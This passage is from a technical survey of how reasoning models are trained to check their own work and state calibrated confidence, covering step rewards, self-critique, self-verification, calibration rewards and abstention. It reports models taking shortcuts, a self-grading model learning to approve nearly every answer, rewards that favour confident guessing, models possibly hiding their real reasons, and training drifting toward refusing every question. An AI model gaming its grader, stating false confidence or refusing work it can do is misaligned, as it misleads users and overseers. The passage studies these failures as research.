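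The study also told three strong models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, while refusals rose from zero to 22.5%. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore come from shortcuts, and the models had no better method to use instead. A reward for sound derivations would have to give some credit for declining, or guessing would remain the best policy on hard problems.

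### Arguments without an answer key

Step rewards would be especially valuable against motivated reasoning, which often concerns questions with no answer key. But completion labels need a known answer, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong. People can label steps without an answer key, and some rationalizations would be easy to mark. For example, Howe and Carroll's model played down a year's wait so that it could recommend the immediate reward, and a labeler could have flagged the sentence that did this as a distortion of the model's instructions.

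Neglected evidence is harder to penalize, because a trace that never mentions an objection has no bad step to mark. The average and minimum of its step scores can both be perfect. To catch omissions, a scorer would need a list of relevant considerations, written before it reads the trace, and would have to deduct points for each one missing. A model could still satisfy this scorer by mentioning every consideration and then ignoring it.

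Comparisons could replace the missing answer key. The 2025 paper on agents learns its step rewards from pairs of attempts at the same task, and models the chance that attempt 1 is the better one as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r_{1,t} - \sum_{t} r_{2,t}\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and r₁,ₜ is the reward for step t of attempt 1. If people could say which of two arguments treats the evidence more fairly, the same formula would distribute their verdict over the steps. It would distribute their taste in style along with it. Any reward for the content of a trace also risks teaching a model to hide its real reasons.

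Posterior GRPO, a training method described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), tries to reward the quality of the reasoning itself when a model writes code. It gives the extra reward only if the finished program is correct, so a model can't gain from good reasoning that leads to a broken program. Arguments about disputed questions have no equivalent test that could decide whether to give the reward.

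## Training models to criticize and check their own reasoning

Step rewards usually come from a second model, which needs its own labels. Developers can also train a model to find mistakes in its own work. In self-critique, a model assesses its own reasoning or answer, whether or not it then revises it. Self-verification is a type of self-critique in which the model judges only whether its answer is correct. The simplest method is to prompt the model for a critique. Later methods train the model to imitate good critiques, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly judging its own answer.

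### The arithmetic of revision

A critique can lead a model to change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and revision fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and breaks half of the flagged right ones. If the model starts at 70% accuracy, the critic flags 18 of the 30 wrong answers in every 100, and revision fixes 9. The critic also flags 14 of the 70 right answers, and revision breaks 7, so accuracy rises by 2 points. If the model starts at 90% accuracy, revision fixes 3 answers and breaks 9, so accuracy falls by 6 points.

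In general, let a be the initial accuracy, d the share of wrong answers flagged, f the share of those that revision fixes, e the share of right answers flagged, and b the share of those that revision breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,d\,f - a\,e\,b$$

With the numbers above, revision breaks even when the model's initial accuracy is 75%. To avoid doing harm, the critic could flag at most 6.7% of right answers for a model that is 90% accurate, and 0.6% for one that is 99% accurate. Strong models therefore need far more careful critics than weak ones. A strong model may have such a critic, since a better solver is often a better judge, and it may also rederive a right answer that it had wrongly doubted. Whether revision helps depends on the model's accuracy on the questions at hand. On problems that a model solves only 30% of the time, the critic in the example would raise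 accuracy by 18 points, so it makes sense to save revision for hard questions.

### Asking for a critique

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two, or 13 fewer correct answers on 200 questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options often look relevant.

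Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. This sets e to zero, so revision can't lower accuracy. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If each wrong first answer had instead been followed by two random guesses among the other four options, accuracy would have been almost as high, at about 88%.

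Another reported gain from self-correction came from a vague first prompt. In an earlier study's constrained writing task, the critique prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt left unclear. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

These models were not reasoning models, and none had received training in self-correction.

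### Learning to leave right answers alone

A year later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that training could make revision useful. The researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate corrections built from its own answers to competition problems. The table gives the model's accuracy on its first and second attempts, and the share of all problems on which the second attempt corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

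| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

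The untrained model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and made 30% of its right answers wrong. Imitation mostly taught it to make fewer changes, and in the last row the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. As imitation training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own.

The team's method, SCoRe, trains a model with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving from one to the other. Without the bonus, a model would earn just as much reward by writing its best answer first and repeating it.

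After this training, second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than first attempts. The paper's main figure of 15.6 points is the difference between that gain and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss from first to second attempt. The share of problems where the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The remaining 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers.

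### Training on a model's own critiques

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to reasoning models in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. They had a model answer mathematics problems and then criticize each answer. They kept the critiques that ended in the correct answer, whether by confirming a right solution or repairing a wrong one, and trained the model only on these critiques.

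They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for effective reflection. A judge model, such as GPT-4o, reads the whole trace and scores its reflection from 0 to 10. The score can't exceed 2 if the model being trained rejects a correct step or approves a wrong one. For a higher score, it must locate the error, propose a valid correction, check that correction rigorously, and avoid repeating itself. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions.

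| Training | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 58.5% |
| Imitating its own right answers | 46.1% | 59.1% |
| Imitating its own critiques | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| Critiques, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 65.1% |

For the larger model, training on critiques worked better than training on an equal number of right answers. The last row is harder to interpret because it also includes the general effect of reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison of rewards on AIME 2024, the small model's accuracy leveled off at 42% to 44% with either the outcome reward or the reflection reward alone, and peaked near 49% with both. But the finished model scored only 44.2% on the same test in the main results, so little of that advantage may have lasted.

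Wang and colleagues also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", the share of words such as "wait" that occur in responses with correct answers. A higher ratio doesn't show that reflection caused the improvement, because the ratio will also rise if the model gets more answers correct for any other reason.

A better test had the 7-billion-parameter model revise another model's solutions to 30 AIME problems, 7 of which were right. Before training, it fixed one wrong solution and broke two right ones. After training on critiques, it fixed four and broke one. After reinforcement learning, it fixed nine and broke one, for a final accuracy of 50.0%. This was lower than the 63.1% the same trained model averaged when it solved the problems from scratch.

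### Training only on verdicts

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to judge answers also teaches a model to produce them. They trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics for 1,000 steps. One version received the usual outcome reward for solving problems. Another was given a problem and one of its own answers, and was rewarded only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved every answer would earn the reward only half the time. A third version alternated between the two tasks.

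| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens | Trained to verify: accuracy | Tokens | Alternating: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 | 40.3% |

Training on verdicts alone gave about the same average accuracy as training on solutions, with much shorter responses. But on the hardest problems, from AIME 2025, the largest model solved only 11.7% after training on verdicts, compared with 18.1% after training on solutions.

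This comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so it can't show how much either kind of training helped. In a separate test of the smallest model on MATH-500, using majority votes over many answers, the original model scored 52.2%, compared with 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. Both gains are small, so the similar results may partly mean that training to solve had not achieved much.

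Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve verification, which holds for their two smaller models but not the largest. When judging another model's solutions, the largest model improved by 4.4 points after training to solve and by 5.0 after training to verify.

To test whether the models used their new verification skill while reasoning, the team had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to verify reached the right answer clearly more often than the model trained to solve. This is better evidence that the model checks its reasoning than shorter responses are, but all the models were small and all the tasks were mathematical.

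Meituan, a Chinese technology company whose researchers took part in that study, has used self-verification to train a 560-billion-parameter model. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), when the model stops improving, training switches to a verification phase in which the model judges its own attempts, with an emphasis on difficult cases. The influence of these verdicts depends on the quality of the attempts, which should discourage the model from earning easy rewards by judging poor work. The company reports that this phase made training faster and improved performance, but gives no figures for a model trained without it.

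### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based part of the reward on how accurately the model assessed its own proof.

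The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). At first, it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it described were invented. The team then also trained it to review such analyses, using examples scored by experts, and made the verifier's reward depend on whether the faults it described were real. The average quality of its analyses, as judged by this review, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

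The model that writes proofs must end each response with an analysis and a score for its own proof. If the verifier's score is s, the self-assigned score is s′ and the quality of the analysis is m, the reward for a properly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

The table assumes that the analysis is otherwise perfect (m = 1).

| Verifier's score | Self-assigned score | Reward |
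|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns something, while a false claim of success earns nothing. The model can't profit from writing bad proofs and confessing, because a good proof earns at least 0.76. Its best strategy is to find the faults and repair them before finishing. The reward doesn't ask for degrees of doubt, however. If a proof is either perfect or worthless and the model thinks it 60% likely to be perfect, the score of 1 has the highest expected reward. (Rewards for numerical confidence need a different formula.)

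According to expert graders, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results required an extensive search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In a simpler test, the model wrote and refined 32 proofs per problem and picked the one it had scored highest. The chosen proofs were much better than average, so the model's scores reflected proof quality. But the verifier that judged proof quality in this test also supplied the training reward, and Shao and colleagues did not publish results for training without the self-assessment term in the reward.

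### Learning to approve everything

During this training, the prover's reward comes from a verifier that the prover's updates don't change. If the same network both wrote and graded the answers, it could raise its reward by grading more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse".

Researchers trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, to follow detailed instructions. Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist. For example, a prompt might ask for three bullet points and a mention of Paris but forbid the word "travel". Its checklist would have three items, and a response that met two of them would score 2/3. Command R7B graded its own responses against these checklists during training. By step 400, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. This drop is consistent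 with the model having learned to approve nearly everything when grading itself.

The cause is visible in the formula for the update. Let π(y) be the probability of response y and r(y) the reward that the model assigns to it. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla r(y)$$

The first sum makes well-graded responses more probable. The second raises the grades of responses the model already writes, and it is zero if the grader is a separate, fixed network. Once every response gets the top grade, all the advantages in a group are zero, and training no longer pushes the model toward better responses.

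To correct this, the model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random errors. It also continues to train as a grader, partly on examples with known labels and partly on its own recent responses, which it labels only when most of its judgments agree. When a response fails overall but some judgments approve an item, a penalty makes the model less likely to approve that item.

With known labels, three judgments per item and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% on IFEval. A weaker penalty raised the score to 75.6%, perhaps because the penalty also applies to items that a failed response does meet. Adding the model's recent responses brought the score to 76.3%, and eight judgments per item brought it to 77.0%.

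Training with separate graders from OpenAI's open gpt-oss family worked much better, with scores of 84.2% and 85.0%. Those runs lasted 500 steps and the self-grading runs only 100, so the difference isn't entirely due to the grader. When a fixed copy of the original model did the grading, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started. Keeping the grader fixed prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing useful from its own unimproved judgment. The 3-point gain from the full remedy may therefore depend on the known labels, which gave the model outside information.

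### Shared blind spots

A model that misunderstands a concept is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks its answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of training and prompting with written feedback, cites evidence that self-correction gets worse when the model critiquing an answer has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote it.

Blind spots can turn the gain calculated earlier into a loss. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are slips and the other half come from misconceptions. If the critic still flags 60% of the slips but none of the others, it catches only 30% of all wrong answers. At 70% accuracy, revision then fixes 4.5 answers in 100 and breaks 7, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points instead of rising by 2.

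Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, because averaging can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Debate between copies of a model has the same weakness. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers to word problems, debate using nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

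Evidence from outside the model, such as a failed software test or a search result, can expose an error that no copy of the model would detect. The model may still attribute a failed test to the wrong part of its program. For many questions, no outside evidence is available.

### Whether "wait" marks a real check

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check", but these words don't show that the model checked anything. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a reasoning trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

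On competition problems, almost 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the probability by at most half a percentage point. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example with altered numbers, the trace still contained a correct check, but the model did not use it and gave the wrong answer.

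A low score doesn't prove that a check was only a habit. A careful check of a correct result should leave the answer unchanged, and most steps will score low on an easy problem that the model can solve without its trace. The version with altered earlier steps is a better test because it gives a real check something to correct.

Models also sometimes correct errors without writing anything about them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" into traces on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to the end of the trace and then gave the right final answer. They corrected it within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the team hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem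 again.

Such silent recovery was much rarer for natural mistakes. It occurred in less than 2% of ordinary traces, but most ordinary traces contained no error to recover from. Among traces that had reached a wrong conclusion, the highest rate for any of the four models was about 11%. As in von Recum and colleagues' tests, recovery from inserted errors probably overstates how well models recover from their own.

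To examine the models' internal activity during silent recovery, Phan and colleagues averaged each model's activations as it wrote correct answers after corrupted traces, then subtracted the average for correct answers after sound traces. In the largest model, the output words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait", "however" and "but". In Qwen3-4B, they included "wrongly" and "Nope". The word "wait" thus has some connection to error detection, although these words might also reflect the contradiction between a wrong trace and a correct answer.

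Adding this difference to the activations made the models better at finding errors. When Qwen3-4B continued from inserted mistakes, adding the difference raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On sets of worked solutions, the models found roughly 5% more of the errors, but in a few cases they also rejected more correct solutions.

Accuracy on ordinary problems improved much less. On AIME 2024, it stayed the same for two models and rose by one problem out of 30 for the other two. On AIME 2025, only Qwen3-4B improved, by two problems out of 30. It also gained 5.2 points on grade-school problems, but from a baseline of 57.7%, while the paper elsewhere reports 96% accuracy for this model on such problems. On MATH-500, where it already solved 93.0% of the problems, making it more critical lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

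## Rewards for accurate statements of confidence

A model that can only label its answer right or wrong cannot express 60% confidence. Several groups have therefore trained models to state a probability with each answer, and have based part of the reward on how well that probability predicts whether the answer is correct.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favors guessing

An outcome reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model can call a guess 95% certain without penalty, even if the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. The reward also gives no credit for "I don't know", so making that guess has a higher expected reward than declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that outcome rewards therefore select against declining on every kind of question. It cites a benchmark on which reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that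 average covers only two pairs of models.

### A penalty that favors honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence q and a result a (1 for right, 0 for wrong) into a penalty. The rule is proper if, for any true chance p of being right, the average penalty is lowest when q equals p. The Brier score of a single answer, (q − a)², has this property, because its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

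Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, and let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the squared penalty (q − a)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average is lowest only at q = p. This makes the penalty proper, meaning that a model does best by stating the true probability. The absolute penalty |q − a| isn't proper. At p = 0.6 its average is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a model would do best to claim certainty.

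Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the outcome reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6 confidence, and 0.20 if it states 1.0. The highest average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model still has an incentive to be accurate. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 raises this maximum from 0.36 to 0.64. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence avoids the penalty but receives no reward.

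Not every proper rule keeps this incentive. The logarithmic score, another standard one, charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With an honest 60%, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error. The honest attempt wins only above a chance of about 65%. In general, if S(q, a) is the penalty, the best attainable reward changes with p at the rate

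$$1 - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big]$$

For the Brier score, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so the rate is never negative. For the logarithmic score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the rate becomes negative when p is small enough. A bounded penalty can also be too large. If the Brier score counted twice, an honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct would receive a lower reward than a deliberate error.

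Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next. It could also answer −1, which was never right. Under the logarithmic score, the model answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with 0% accuracy. Under the Brier score, its accuracy reached 34.4%. On realistic questions, the logarithmic score gave slightly worse results but didn't cause this collapse. Training on the Brier score alone, without the outcome reward, did cause the model to collapse into giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

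### What RLCR improved

In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the required paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that doubt was often justified. For comparison, they trained models with the outcome reward alone, then trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict when those models' answers were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points, and "elsewhere" means the average over question sets from other domains.

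| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, outcome reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, outcome reward | 72.9% | 26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 49 | 0.52 |
| The same, with classifier | 72.9% | 10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 33 | 0.55 |
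| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 25 | 0.60 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy in the training domain and greatly improved calibration. Its advantage over the classifier is less consistent. On mathematics the two had the same ECE, and the classifier was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did better elsewhere and needs one model instead of two, but its calibration error there was still large, at 21 to 25 points.

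The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the outcome-trained HotpotQA model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 37 to 34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 9 even without its analysis. Omitting the analysis also reduced the RLCR model's token use from 249 to 113 per answer.

On CommonsenseQA, where every method was about 90% accurate, the outcome-trained model seemed well calibrated only because it stated 85% to 100% on everything.

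### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions. Their model states two numbers, its confidence q in the answer and its confidence v in the reasoning. The reward extends RLCR's:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 - \lambda_{+}(q-v)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 - \lambda_{-}v^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

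With both weights at 1, and with q = 0.9 and v = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.83 and a wrong one loses 1.06.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16 on other subjects, compared with 20 when trained with RLCR. Its accuracy on those subjects was 47.3%, compared with 46.0% with RLCR and 47.6% with the outcome reward. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ECE on other subjects fell from 28 to 19.

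However, this reward is no longer proper. With both weights at 1 and a 60% chance of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning, and any positive weights push the best q below p. Understating confidence helps an overconfident model, so part of the gain may come from lower confidence overall rather than better judgment of individual answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects fit this explanation, since its AUC was 0.54 under both methods. With Qwen3-8B, AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 on other subjects and from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics, so for that model the method did more than lower its stated confidence.

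### Numbers that cluster

A model can learn to state a particular confidence only if it sometimes states that value during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three small reasoning models. The models gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. The paper proves that the training signal for each value shrinks in proportion to the value's frequency. If a model states 30% once in a thousand answers, a group of 16 samples will contain that value less than 2% of the time, so RLCR mostly moves probability among the few values the model already uses. After this training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence differed by only 9.7%.

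*CALIBER* (2026) met a similar problem when it had models state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The estimates made before reasoning settled on a few values and stayed there until the team added an initial training stage devoted to them.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model by imitation before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Training uses equal numbers of examples at every target, and the model imitates the reasoning only in right responses. On mathematics, CalibSFT alone gave about the same ECE as RLCR (14.2 and 14.5), but without RLCR's gain in accuracy. Using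 both lowered the ECE to 8.6.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two new tokens, H and L, for high and low confidence. At the end of each response, a program reads the model's probabilities for the two tokens and computes

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}$$

The confidence value c can be anything between 0 and 1 and is always the same for the same text. Because c is a smooth function of the network's parameters, training can directly reduce the squared gap between c and its target. With a sampled number such as "0.9", the algorithm gets only a score, from which it has to estimate which way to adjust the parameters. When CREDO trains the answers, it also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a right answer with a c of 0.2.

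For mathematics answers, RLCR's stated numbers gave only 15 different cutoffs for deciding which answers to trust, while CREDO's readout gave 372. But CREDO's number never appears in the text, so the developer has to extract it and show it to the user.

All three groups tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics and trained their own RLCR model for comparison. They used different problems, so only results in the same row can be compared fairly.

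| Method | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: new method | ECE: RLCR | ECE: new method | AUC: RLCR | AUC: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ARC | 66.0% | 66.1% | 16 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 65.3% | 67.2% | 14.5 | 8.6 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| CREDO (one run) | 68.2% | 75.3% | 16.7 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Outside the training domain, RL-ARC lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 22 to 17, and CalibSFT lowered it from 31 to 18. CREDO, trained on programming and tested on mathematics, had an ECE of 12, compared with 17 for RLCR.

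CREDO has the best figures, but RLCR was a weak baseline for accuracy in that study, since the outcome reward alone reached 71.7%. Much of the improvement in calibration didn't require training the answer and the confidence together. When Fan and colleagues attached a separate predictor of correctness to a model trained with the outcome reward, the ECE on mathematics was 10.6, close to CREDO's 9.4. The difference was larger on programming, where the separate predictor had an ECE of 12.5 and CREDO had 5.2.

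CREDO's target, like CalibSFT's, combines a response's result with the success rate on the question. This makes the target less noisy but pulls confidence toward that success rate. With CREDO's settings, if half the attempts at a question succeed and the model can tell for certain that one of them is right, the best confidence readout for that attempt is still 0.78.

### Several answers, each with a weight

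When the evidence fits more than one answer, a single answer with a confidence score leaves out the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three. In one medical example, the model gave confidences of 0.4 for tuberculosis, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.3 for bronchitis.

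On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average and used 510 tokens. Three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR included 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On short programming tasks, the first answer's accuracy improved from 27% to 48%.

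The model that gives three answers was poorly calibrated on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Its answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so their confidences should usually have summed to much less than 1. They still summed to about 1, and the ECE of the first answer was 31, compared with 13 for the single-answer model. The model didn't try lower totals often enough during training to learn to use them, much as single confidences stay near a few high values.

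### Paying a model to decline

A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is therefore better than saying "I don't know" only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% when λ is 3.

Training may not find this policy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Answering everything earns −0.6 per question, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the easier half earns 0.3. If the model can't yet tell the halves apart, training makes refusal more likely on both, and the average reward rises as the model stops answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that under certain conditions this drift toward refusing everything reinforces itself.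 Once answers become rare, the training signal that would restore them almost vanishes, as does the effect of the usual penalty on distance from the original model. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered.

GRPO also distorts the incentive by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If only one of 16 samples attempts an answer, its advantage is +3.9 if right and −3.9 if wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but in such groups answering breaks even at 50%.

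Rewarding refusals instead of penalizing errors carries a similar risk that the model will learn to decline nearly everything. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) compare the average reward for attempting an answer with a fixed reward for "I don't know". Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on about 70% of grade-school problems, so with a reward of 1 for a right answer, attempting earns more on average than declining if the reward for declining is below 0.7. No run below this threshold ended with the model declining nearly everything. Just above it, a run could still avoid that outcome if the model's accuracy improved fast enough.

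*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for declining a question when the model's estimated chance of success is lower. Rewarding efficient reasoning may also help. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the abstention rate on underspecified tasks by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four model families.

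Che and colleagues instead recommend training in which the model answers every question and is rewarded for correctness and by a proper score for its stated confidence. A program then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. This is essentially RLCR with a filter. A hospital and a trivia game can use the same model with different thresholds, but the method works only as well as the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

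### Questions without a key, and very long traces

RLCR needs an answer key for both parts of its reward. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains calibration without one, but researchers still need known answers to measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Unlike forecasts, which eventually resolve, disputed moral or political questions never get a known answer, so there is no success rate to compare with a stated confidence of 80%. The Martingale Score could at least test whether a model's beliefs about these questions still move in a predictable direction as it reasons.

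The traces in these experiments were also short. Damani and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 tokens for HotpotQA and 4,096 for mathematics, and Fan and colleagues capped them at 8,192. Wang and colleagues tested larger budgets on AIME 2026, where CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE from 22.7 to 11.0 at 10,000 tokens. Current models can spend several times as many tokens on one problem. The trained models were small, with at most 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the leading models would respond similarly.

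Agents also need to judge their chance of success while a task is still under way. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains small Qwen models to state their confidence that they will succeed at each step of text games and simulated shopping, and compares them with a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the output. This control is necessary because an agent that is still searching at step 40 has probably failed, and predicting that requires no insight into its own reasoning.
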